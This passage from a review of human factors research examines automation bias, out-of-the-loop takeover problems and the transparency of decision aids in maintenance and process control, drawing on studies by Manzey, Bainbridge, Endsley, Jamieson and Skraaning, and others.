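Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The aid misled many people who could probably have found the answer themselves. In earlier experiments on the same kind of task, 21% to 75% of participants made this error.

The three aids did not differ significantly, although slides from NASA describe a general pattern in which more automation helps more when it works and causes greater problems when it fails. With 14 people in each group, one person counts for seven percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The task may also have hidden a difference, because each fault in the capsule had one matching repair order, and anyone who accepted the diagnosis had in effect accepted the repair too. The pump's worn bearing, by contrast,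 allows several responses.

Only 7 of the 18 had skipped necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Participants who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit. Those who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these people had looked at the readings without taking them in, which a log of clicks would not show.

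A follow-up experiment with 88 engineering students tested this explanation. All of them used the aid that acted on approval, and it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected that diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the person had checked and how those readings related to each other.

Eleven participants accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, six of them without checking everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when it was much too low. Only one participant knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

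This evidence suggests that people rarely notice a contradiction and then accept the aid's diagnosis anyway. However, the three who remembered a normal flow may have briefly noticed the low reading and later misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had accepted. Questions asked after a decision cannot rule this out, and five people are too few to settle it. The timing data from the first experiment make inattention more likely, since noticing a contradiction should have slowed people down.

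Lack of knowledge probably explains few of these errors, because the researchers had trained and tested all the participants. Plants cannot assume that their staff are as well prepared. In *Large Language Model-based Chatbot for Improving Human-Centricity in Maintenance Planning and Operations*, Kohl, Eschenbacher and colleagues write that firms often have to hire maintenance workers who do not fully meet the requirements, and they present their chatbot partly as a way to support such workers. The workers who depend most on an aid's advice may therefore be the least able to judge it.

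### What one bad diagnosis changes

The follow-up experiment also varied participants' earlier experience with the aid. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the other half had not seen the aid fail. Within each half, some then saw 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and others saw 20.

| Experience before the final wrong diagnosis | Accepted it after 5 correct diagnoses | Accepted it after 20 correct diagnoses |
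|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The early failure reduced the error rate from 9 in 44 to 2 in 44. In the longer sessions, participants who had experienced it also checked more of the necessary readings (97.4% compared with 92.0%). Their trust in the aid dropped sharply and then slowly recovered, but they kept up the extra checking throughout. A plant that surveys its technicians about trust might therefore learn little about how carefully they check.

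A longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors, which goes against the idea that people grow steadily more careless. But the longest run lasted about two hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that such carelessness normally develops over months or years, and that laboratory results may understate it.

The benefit of an early failure seems to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias. Both findings can be true if a warning does little and experiencing a failure does more. The students in both experiments had received the warning. Experiencing a failure reduced the problem, but two of 44 students still accepted the wrong diagnosis afterwards.

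### Fault-finding on a model CNC machine

*Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024) reports an experiment closer to maintenance. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University built a small circuit to imitate the proximity sensing in a CNC machine, a computer-controlled machine tool that cuts or shapes parts. Such machines use proximity sensors to check, for example, that a safety door is closed. The circuit had nine components (a sensor, a battery, a switch, a light bulb and five cables), and four of them were faulty. Participants tested components with a multimeter and replaced the bad ones.

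The 45 participants, whom the paper calls technicians, worked in three groups of 15. The first 30 were college students with no relevant experience. Half of them used a fault tree, which led them through the possible causes in a fixed order. The other half used what the paper calls an artificial intelligence system, which listed each component's probability of failure. Another 15 people, recruited later, did the same job without an aid.

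| Average per participant | No aid | Fault tree | Probability list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 390 s | 477 s | 563 s |
| Components tested | 6.6 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Workload score | 7.1 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Good parts replaced | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The group without an aid was the fastest. In a comparison of all three groups, only the difference between no aid and the probability list was significant. In the original comparison of the two aids, the fault-tree group was significantly faster than the probability-list group. Workload and needless replacements did not differ significantly.

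These results provide little evidence about artificial intelligence, because the probabilities did not come from a diagnosis. The researchers assigned them at random, within an order that led participants to the last faulty part on the eighth test. Finding all four faults by testing the nine components in a completely random order would also take eight tests on average. The aids therefore offered no useful guidance about where to look first, and reading them took time. The people without an aid needed fewer tests than chance would predict. They may have reasoned from the circuit's behaviour, but they may also have been lucky or, because the researchers recruited them separately, more capable.

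According to the abstract, a new diagnosis system may improve productivity by reducing the number of attempts, but participants with either aid made more attempts than those without. Part of the gap between the two aids came from the display. The researchers calculated that using the probability list took an extra 2.65 seconds per test, and the gap was no longer significant after they subtracted this time. They also estimated from a model of the task that showing only the two most likely components would reduce the load on working memory by 15%, but they did not test this with people.

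The experiment measured how hard participants felt they had worked, but not what they knew about the circuit. The researchers did not ask participants what had caused the faults, add an abnormality that the aid did not cover or have participants repeat the task without the aid. A low workload score would be a good result only if participants had understood the circuit easily rather than simply followed the list. A better test would also vary the quality of the advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports on a study that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions. The study's researchers recommend observing people with good, mediocre and poor AI.

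### Studies of newer aids

Some recent studies involve real diagnostic software, but they focus on outcomes other than what people notice about the machine. Ekström et al. (2026) examined language-model summaries of log files, which people in the automotive industry use to locate faults, and looked at cognitive load, satisfaction and workflow. A summary could do well on all three even if it omitted an odd entry. Cummins, in *The impacts of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had participants identify vehicle faults using a machine-learning aid that either did or did not give explanations. Participants reported their confidence and satisfaction, but confidence, like other self-ratings, is a poor guide to awareness.

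Lukens, Bishof and colleagues developed a way to evaluate software that recommends fault codes for ground vehicles, either in a chat or from a fixed list. This evaluation can measure how often the software picks the right code, but researchers would need to have technicians use the software to learn how often they notice a wrong one.

*Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) uses records of heavy-truck repairs to examine how expert technicians' decisions changed when a tool for predicting breakdowns was introduced. Such records show what technicians repaired and when, and they avoid the artificial setting of a laboratory. They are less suited to showing whether a technician agreed with a prediction after inspecting the truck or simply accepted it.

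### When a diagnosis helps people notice more

A good automated diagnosis can also make a technician more observant. Suppose a newcomer reads "outer-ring wear", finds the 86 Hz peak in the spectrum, listens to the bearing and later holds the damaged ring. After connecting the peak, the sound and the visible crack, the newcomer may recognise the next worn bearing without help. An expert colleague who named the fault would teach in much the same way.

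The capsule experiment offers some support for this. When the students returned to manual work in the fifth block, those who had used an aid diagnosed faults as accurately as they had in the first block, and faster. Manzey and colleagues conclude that people can maintain and develop their knowledge of a system while using a diagnostic aid. However, these students had kept checking the readings, as the researchers had told them to, so the result may not apply to people who accept a diagnosis without checking it.

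When controlling the system by hand, however, the diagnosis and advice groups became better at keeping oxygen in range between the first block and the last, while the action group became slightly worse. The effect was weak and appeared when the researchers combined the diagnosis and advice groups, which had both carried out the actions themselves. It suggests that people kept improving at the parts of the job they still did.

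Aids can also free attention, but people may not direct it to the machine. With an aid, the students more often remembered to record the carbon dioxide level on time. The action group improved at this straight away, yet it spent significantly less time checking diagnoses than the diagnosis group. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) on a similar task had the opposite result. Participants whose aid acted unless they vetoed it spent more time checking than those who only received advice, and they coped better after the aid failed. They had to wait for a fixed veto period and apparently used it to look at the readings. In the later experiment, the action group could finish sooner by confirming at once.

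A technician could also make a diagnosis first and consult the aid afterwards. *Who's the Leader?* (2025), a study of beginners who used ChatGPT to find errors in machine-learning code, suggests that the technician might then reject correct advice more often. Participants who led the work did so, whereas those who blindly followed the chatbot more often accepted wrong advice. Code is easier to test than a pump, because a programmer can rerun it within seconds.

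The students in the capsule also learned quickly whether a repair order was right, because the warning light turned green or stayed red. Maintenance technicians seldom get such clear feedback. Predictions are especially hard to judge, because if someone replaces a bearing early, nobody can see whether it would have outlasted the aid's estimate. Unless somebody examines the old bearing, the technician may go for years without discovering a wrong diagnosis, and so miss the experience that made the students more careful.

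## Automatic action and taking over when it fails

An aid that only diagnoses a fault or recommends a repair does not change how the machine behaves, but software that also acts on the machine changes the behaviour a technician would use to recognise the fault. The shutdown aid changes the cooling-water pump's behaviour all at once by stopping it, while other software changes a machine's behaviour gradually by making small corrections throughout the day.

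The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who take over when such software fails respond more slowly, or perform worse, than if they had done the task by hand throughout. Kaber and Endsley write that people who no longer control a process directly can overlook changes, trust the software too much, lose track of the state of the process and get out of practice. According to slides from SA Technologies, people can also lose track of the automation as well as the system it controls.

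### How a controller can hide a worn pump

Suppose an automatic valve at the pump's outlet keeps the flow of cooling water at 100 litres per second. Whenever the flow starts to fall, a controller opens the valve a little further. With a new pump, the valve is half open. Over several months, sand in the water wears down the impeller, the rotating part that pushes the water. A simplified formula with invented numbers shows the effect:

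flow = 100 × (valve opening / 50%) × pump condition

Pump condition is 1 for a new pump and 0.5 for one that delivers half as much water at the same valve opening.

| Month | Pump condition | Valve opening | Flow (litres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 63% | 100 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 83% | 100 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 100% | 100 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 100% | 80 |

The pump loses half its capacity in five months, but the flow reading does not change. Then the valve reaches its limit and the flow drops by a fifth. Anyone who watches only the flow would think the fault started that month. An operator who now switches to manual control and sets the valve to its usual half-open position will cut the flow to 40 litres per second.

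Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, so that the trend appears only when it is beyond control. She proposed that the software also monitor unusual movement in the process, and that automatic systems should fail obviously. On this pump, the valve opening shows the wear months before the flow does, if a person or a program monitors it.

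Kaber and Endsley describe a similar case in a Boeing 747. One engine gradually lost power, and the autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilot was unaware of the problem until the autopilot failed. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control, seconds before it would have hit the ocean.

The compensation is useful because the plant gets its full supply of cooling water for five months. But without the compensation, the flow would have dropped in the first month, and someone would probably have checked the pump.

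### Why takeover demands more skill

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, noted that designers who distrust human operators still leave them the tasks the designers do not know how to automate. These often include dealing with abnormal conditions, so an operator takes over when something is probably wrong and the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Watching an automatic process does not give the operator practice in diagnosis or control.

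Manual skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which process operators had to move a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only monitored for a long time may perform like an inexperienced one. The swings also make it hard for the operator to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong.

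Knowledge of how a process behaves also develops through use. People remember what they use often, and they learn which strategies work by trying them and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this without practical exercises. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The aircraft mechanics NLR interviewed had all worked on older aircraft and may be in the same position as those former manual operators.

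Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over immediately makes the first decisions with very little information.

People cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, so asking operators to monitor more carefully does not solve the problem. An alarm has to do the monitoring, and then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to log the readings does not guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

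Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops and how much a shutdown costs. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, software should do it. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, while a well-practised manual response to slower ones can gain time for diagnosis. To stay in practice, operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift or train on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so the training should also teach general strategies for solving problems. She added that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to intervene.

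Bainbridge supported this with earlier studies and examples from industry, but did not test it in an experiment. If she was right, people who have handed more of a task to automation should be worse at taking over when it fails.

### A navigation aid and moving boxes

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this by comparing the five levels of their own scale in a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. The results suggested that people kept more situation awareness and took over better at intermediate levels than under full automation.

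Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. An operator who watches a program choose a route can follow along without working out what the information means for that choice, which they would have to do if they were choosing the route themselves.

Kaber and Endsley's coloured-box experiment gave a different result. Each student had four ten-minute trials in which to remove boxes before they reached the centre of the screen. In two trials, the automation stopped three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for one minute. In the other two, the researchers used SAGAT to measure perception, comprehension and projection.

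Only comprehension differed significantly between the levels of automation. When the computer selected the boxes or shared in selecting them, students had a better understanding of which boxes had priority and which they had finished than they did under manual control. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to the lighter workload, which may have given the students more time to look at the boxes.

After a failure, however, students recovered better if they had been carrying out part of the task themselves. They took longer to regain control and dealt with fewer boxes if they had been using batch processing or automated decision making, both of which let them queue boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley suspected that the students had been thinking about the next boxes rather than what was happening at that moment.

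Automated decision making therefore led to good comprehension scores but poor recovery. A designer who tested only awareness would have rated it among the better levels. The students received control automatically and did not have to find out what had failed, so the experiment provides little evidence about diagnosis.

### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments to test whether a higher degree of automation leads to worse takeover. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom. They then ranked the same conditions by result, treating two as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. To compare the two rankings, they used a measure called Kendall's tau, which can be written as:

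τ = (C − D) / √(P × U)

P is the number of pairs of conditions, C is the number in which more automation goes with a higher score, D is the number in which it goes with a lower score, and U is the number in which the scores differ. If all the scores are tied, the experiment counts as 0.

Suppose a plant tests three aids, and operators take over worst after using the most automated one but equally well after the other two. In two of the three pairs, takeover is worse with the more automated aid, and the third pair is tied, so τ = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.82. If each increase in automation made takeover significantly worse, τ would be −1.

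The researchers averaged τ over the experiments that reported each measure.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task, automation working | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance on a second task, automation working | 8 | 0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance on the main task after takeover | 9 | −0.34 |

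More automation clearly improved routine performance but tended to make takeover worse. Wickens named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The average reduction in workload was weak and did not pass the researchers' own significance test. The decline in awareness only just reached the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.049), and would have missed it if the researchers had tested for a change in either direction.

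The awareness measure combined SAGAT scores and self-ratings with errors that might result from poor awareness, such as following wrong advice. The capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues contributed −0.71, which is the value the formula gives when a group without an aid does best and three groups with aids are tied, as in the results for the wrong diagnosis. The figure therefore suggests that having an aid was worse than having none, but not that more automation was worse than less.

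Six of the experiments compared aids that only provided or analysed information with aids that also chose a response. For this comparison, the average τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for takeover. The researchers concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over. The advice is plausible, but the −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six experiments, run by largely the same researchers. One was the capsule experiment, where the decline in manual control was weak. Because τ uses only rank order, even a weak decline can produce a value near −1.

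The coloured-box experiment showed the opposite trend for awareness, with a τ of 0.60. The meta-analysis also records that workload rose with automation in that experiment (0.80), but *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports lower workload when the computer made the selections. With so few experiments, one questionable value can noticeably change an average.

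### Air traffic conflicts that the automation missed

A larger experiment has since tested takeover directly. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 undergraduates control simulated air traffic. The students' main job was to spot pairs of aircraft that would come too close together and send one aircraft in each pair higher.

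All the students first practised by hand. Then 102 of them used an aid that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, but left the students to judge which pairs would come too close and to intervene. The other 102 used automation that found and resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups, the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six, which the students had to find and resolve.

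The students whose automation acted for them took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve a missed conflict than those who used highlighting, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of these conflicts they resolved. The highlighting group had been judging pairs and intervening throughout, so they also had more practice at what the takeover required. No group worked entirely by hand during the test, so the delay measures the effect of more automation compared with less, rather than the full out-of-the-loop problem.

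Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues used these ratings to predict how well each student would handle the next missed conflict. The odds of resolving it fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point that a student rated their workload above their own average, and by a factor of 1.40 for each point of fatigue. A student who normally resolved 80% of missed conflicts would resolve about 70% after a one-point rise in workload.

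Higher trust was associated with better accuracy, and the odds of a correct response were 1.36 times as high for each additional point of trust. Engagement did not predict accuracy when the two groups were combined, and none of the four ratings predicted response time.

These predictions are not yet reliable enough to use in a plant. In an earlier experiment with the same automatic conflict resolution, Griffiths and colleagues found that students took over more slowly when their trust rose, and that workload made no difference. The new experiment reproduced neither result. Its workload result also fits poorly with the idea that people take over less well from automation because it leaves them with too little to do. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so the experiment cannot show whether poorer awareness caused the 12-second delay.

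### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants other than students. When they looked at those four separately, they found little sign of a trade-off. More automation made no significant difference to air traffic controllers on any measure. It improved airline pilots' decisions, but it worsened routine performance in one of the two experiments with military personnel.

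Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators. The operators handled complex scenarios at four levels of procedure automation in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. The level of automation had no significant effect on routine performance or workload, but situation awareness rose greatly as automation increased (τ = 1). They gave no figure for performance after takeover.

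Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), list nuclear simulator studies going back to 1997. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the trade-off with expert operators doing realistic control tasks and did not find it.

According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepts that experiments on levels of automation have given inconsistent results. He still wants to keep the levels, because they are convenient and designers have nothing better, and he proposes more detailed ones. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly is not convenient, and they doubt that more detail would improve it. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that a revised trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns.

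Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear experiment did not properly test the model. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each of the five criticisms and still doubted that the model applies to complex work.

The rise in awareness among nuclear operators is evidence against the claim that automation generally makes people less aware, but it does not show that automation leaves their ability to take over unharmed. Testing that requires a study in which the automation fails, operators have to do the work themselves, and their performance is compared with that of operators who had been doing it all along.

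### Signallers and a closed platform

Rail signallers decide which route each train takes through junctions and stations. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three ways of doing this, all common on British railways. With manual control, the signaller sets every route. With Auto-Routes, the system sends each arriving train along a preset path, and the signaller steps in when a train needs a different one. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) uses the timetable and the trains' positions and delays to choose routes and resolve conflicts.

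Six signallers from a London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, worked with all three in a training simulator. Halfway through each 30-minute session, a researcher announced the closure of a platform at a busy station. ARS could not reliably handle the closure, so the signallers had to route trains around the platform themselves.

| Average per signaller | Manual | Auto-Routes | ARS |
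|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure (scale of 1 to 9) | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Performance against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Time spent sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | 22 s | 236 s | 365 s |

Workload was lowest with ARS throughout, but it also rose most sharply with ARS after the closure. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the signallers had to make an effort to re-engage and build up their awareness. They did not measure awareness because they had no validated test of it for signalling. Performance was significantly better with either form of automation than under manual control, but the simulator scored each session as a whole, so the results do not show how well the signallers coped with the closure.

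The signallers took over only part of the work from ARS, which continued to route trains elsewhere. They also spent more time placing "reminders", on-screen markers that block a piece of track, to stop ARS from sending trains the wrong way. Knowing how to control ARS was part of handling the disruption, and students in a laboratory have little time to learn such methods.

### Why the results disagree

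Small experiments probably account for some of the disagreement. The delay that Griffiths and colleagues found was 0.46 standard deviations. An effect of that size would reach significance in about nine out of ten experiments with 102 people per group, but in about one in five with 14 per group, as in the capsule experiment. The meta-analysis counted non-significant differences as ties, so some of those ties may be real effects that the experiments were too small to detect. Low power cannot explain the nuclear result on awareness, though, because that was a large effect in the opposite direction.

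Expertise might partly protect people when automation fails, because experts can draw on years of knowledge. This fits Bainbridge's concern about plants that rely on former manual operators. But the airline pilots in the icing experiment made worse decisions with a wrong recommendation than with no aid, so expertise cannot protect people fully. The meta-analysis found no difference between experts and students, but it included too few experts to settle the matter.

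Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the complex systems used in real work differ in kind from simple ones, so results from students who learned a task in a few hours may not apply to them. But complexity alone does not explain the higher awareness, because Kaber and Endsley also found better comprehension with a simple on-screen task. In both cases, automation may have given people more time to look at the system as a whole.

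How people use that time probably matters. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a meta-analysis, found that automation reduced drivers' awareness when they were doing something unrelated to driving. Nuclear operators in a simulator have little to watch except the plant. A technician with six other jobs is more like the distracted driver, so the nuclear result may not apply to technicians, even though they are also experts.

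Failures are also much more common in experiments than in real work. The air traffic automation missed one conflict in five, and the students knew they had to watch for misses. Operators in a training simulator expect something to go wrong. People in a plant where automatic control has worked for three years may be less prepared than either group, so these experiments could underestimate the problem.

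The interface could also matter. The meta-analysis found no clear effect of how the experiments displayed the automation, but reported having too little data to rule one out. Balfe and colleagues note that the levels do not describe how much feedback a system gives or how easy it is to understand.

### When the technician arrives afterwards

In most of these experiments, the person who took over was already watching the process. But a technician may be at home when the shutdown aid stops the pump, and may not hear about the fault until an hour later. Bainbridge's point about recent knowledge applies strongly here, because the technician did not see how the pump behaved in the minutes before it stopped.

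A technician usually has more time, however. Twelve seconds can matter to an air traffic controller, and perhaps to the operator who has to start the spare pump, but not to a technician whose repair takes all morning. The laboratory findings on response time therefore apply mainly to protecting the machine and keeping the plant running. The repair depends more on whether the technician can still find the cause.

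Finding the cause can be harder because the software has changed the evidence. If the flow drops in the sixth month, a technician who goes to the worn pump will find the outlet valve fully open. The controller opened it in response to the worn impeller, but the technician could mistake this for a stuck valve or a faulty controller. A record of the valve opening over the past six months would show a steady increase, whereas a stuck valve might show a sudden jump. If the software stored only the flow, the technician cannot make that comparison.

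The operator may also have changed something before the technician arrived, for example by switching the valve to manual and closing it halfway. The low flow would then result from both the wear and the new valve position. The technician has to work out, in order, what the machine did, how the controller responded and what the operator did afterwards.

Automatic recovery can remove the reason for a technician's visit. If software restarts a pump after each brief stop and the flow returns to normal, people might not call a technician until a restart fails. The technician may then find a fault that has been developing for weeks.

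The students in the capsule experiment could still diagnose faults by hand after two hours of using an aid. But none of these experiments tested whether a technician who arrives after an automatic shutdown diagnoses a machine worse than one who saw the fault develop.

Restarting the pump could bring back the noise and vibration, which would help the technician test the aid's explanation. But if the bearing is about to fail, even a short run could damage the shaft. The technician may therefore have to take the pump apart without having observed the fault.

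## Displays and explanations that keep machine behaviour visible

Adding the last hour of vibration and temperature readings to the shutdown aid's notice would help a technician find the cause without changing the aid's level of automation. Better displays like this might let a plant keep its automation and still have technicians who know what the machines are doing.

### Four kinds of information

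An aid can display four kinds of information, and a technician can do different things with each.

| Information | Example from the pump | What it helps the technician do |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's raw behaviour | Six weeks of vibration readings, and a spectrum with peaks at 86 Hz and 48 Hz | Notice something the aid has no category for |
| The aid's current action | "Recommending a new bearing on Thursday" | Avoid working against the aid |
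| The aid's reasons | "The 86 Hz peak matches outer-ring wear" | Compare the evidence with the pump |
| The aid's uncertainty or limits | "85% probability; this program does not check for misalignment" | Decide how carefully to check |

Only the raw behaviour shown on the display describes the pump directly, since the other information describes the decision aid, although the aid's reasons may include some readings from the pump. A technician can therefore understand exactly why the aid recommends a new bearing and still not know that the shafts are misaligned.

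*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes two ways researchers use the word "transparency". In the "seeing-through" sense, the automation seems to disappear, as when a remote-controlled arm lets its operator feel an object almost as if by hand. In the "seeing-into" sense, the display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Nearly all research on decision aids concerns the second sense, which is also what "transparency" means here.

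### Chen's model of transparency

The best-known model comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents it for people who work with "agents", meaning robots or programs that pursue goals with some independence. Its three levels come from Endsley's account of situation awareness. The examples show how the recommendation aid could meet each level, using invented probabilities.

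| Level | What the display shows about the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | "Replace the bearing on Thursday" |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | "Vibration has risen from 2.8 to 4.9 in six weeks. No spare bearing will arrive before Wednesday" |
| 3 | The outcomes it predicts, and how uncertain they are | "95% chance of lasting until Thursday, 60% chance of lasting until the stop after that" |

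Unlike Endsley's levels, Chen's don't have to build on each other. Chen and colleagues point out that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. An operator deciding at night whether to approve the aid's proposed shutdown could reasonably skip the reasoning behind it.

Endsley's levels also describe how well a person understands the surroundings, whereas Chen's describe what a person needs to know about the agent. This difference matters in maintenance because the three example messages fully satisfy Chen's model without mentioning the 48 Hz peak.

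Transparency is meant to help people accept an aid's good advice and reject its bad advice. Chen and colleagues did not expect it to increase trust in every case, because people should trust an aid less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. Chen and colleagues expected the extra information to increase workload, because people have more to read. They recommended graphics that people can take in quickly, such as icons that vary in size or opacity.

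*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* presents a later version of the model in which transparency runs in both directions, so the agent also receives information about the person. A maintenance aid could use this information. If a technician has just replaced the accelerometer cable, the aid should take that into account before it interprets a sudden change in vibration.

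### Seventeen experiments

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments from 2000 to the start of 2021 that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. They found 1,714 records, and 17 studies met their criteria. Nine were military, mostly about drones or support for ground troops. The others involved self-driving cars, aviation, civil defence, robotics and a nuclear control room, and none of the 17 involved maintenance.

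Transparency improved situation awareness in some of the nine studies that measured it and made no difference in the rest. Workload increased in only two studies, which suggests that Chen's concern about extra reading is manageable. In one, people looked at the display for longer, and in the other they had more text to read.

In six of the studies, participants had to accept or reject recommendations, as a maintenance technician would. Several of these studies found that people became better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, without extra workload. This is encouraging for maintenance aids, but the evidence concerns decisions rather than awareness. Only one of the six studies measured awareness, and it found an improvement on SAGAT but not on SART.

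Transparency can also discourage checking. In one of the six studies, airline pilots verified an automated planner's suggested diversions less often when the planner was more transparent. Less checking is fine if the display already contains what the pilots would have looked up, but a display that contains only a convincing reason could encourage automation bias.

The results also leaned towards a benefit when people supervised automation and could step in, but the effect was unclear when they only watched, partly because few of those studies measured performance.

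Three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators, described in the review, suggest that where information appears matters. In the first two, the plant displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, along with other information about the automation. Operators reported less workload, responded faster to problems and detected more of them. Their self-rated awareness improved only in the second experiment, when spoken messages told them what equipment had failed and why. Messages that said what had failed but not why made no difference.

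In the third experiment, a program started up the whole plant while separate displays showed what the program was doing. Awareness and workload did not change, but operators detected fewer process abnormalities. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not easily watch the plant and the program at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. By the same logic, an explanation of a pump diagnosis probably belongs beside the vibration spectrum rather than on its own page.

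Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that performance consistently improved with transparency in their experiments, which used the three-level model. The wider set of 17 studies is less consistent. Twelve of them tested people without expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The reviewers could not calculate an average effect because the studies reported their statistics too differently, so the review shows the general direction of the results but not the size of the benefit.

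### Spotting a faulty model of a hydraulic system

A condition-based maintenance aid recommends maintenance based on a machine's measured condition. In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency (i.e., seeing-into)*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021) tested whether explanations help people notice when such an aid's reasoning is flawed. The participants were 24 chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto, 10 of whom had worked in process operations.

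The students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor malfunction or had failed. The aid always gave its own estimate, which the students could check with a method they had learned beforehand. The method was to read five specified sensor values, look up in a table how probable each value made each state, average the probabilities and choose the state with the highest average.

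Each student worked through 12 cases with each of four displays. One gave no explanation. Another gave feature weights, a chart of how much each reading (or "feature") had contributed to the estimate. A third gave decision rules, if-then statements with the thresholds the aid had applied. The fourth gave both weights and rules.

The aid was wrong in 8 of the 48 cases, two for each display. In four of them, it used a reading that the imaginary company's best practice excluded. In the other four, it gave too much weight to a calculated value too close to its threshold to be dependable. The explanations gave students a chance to see the mistake directly; otherwise, they could discover it only by working out the correct state.

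The table shows the odds of success with each explanation, divided by the odds with none. A figure above 1 favours the explanation.

| Outcome | Weights | Rules | Both | p for the display overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement of the state | 1.52 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 0.15 |
| Correct estimate accepted | 1.61 | 0.88 | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Wrong estimate rejected | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 0.83 |

(The paper prints 0.17 where the table has 1.19, but 0.17 is the regression coefficient, and converting it to an odds ratio gives 1.19.)

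None of these effects was significant, and neither were the differences in trust, workload, confidence or response time. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues conclude that disclosing an aid's rationale does not necessarily improve performance.

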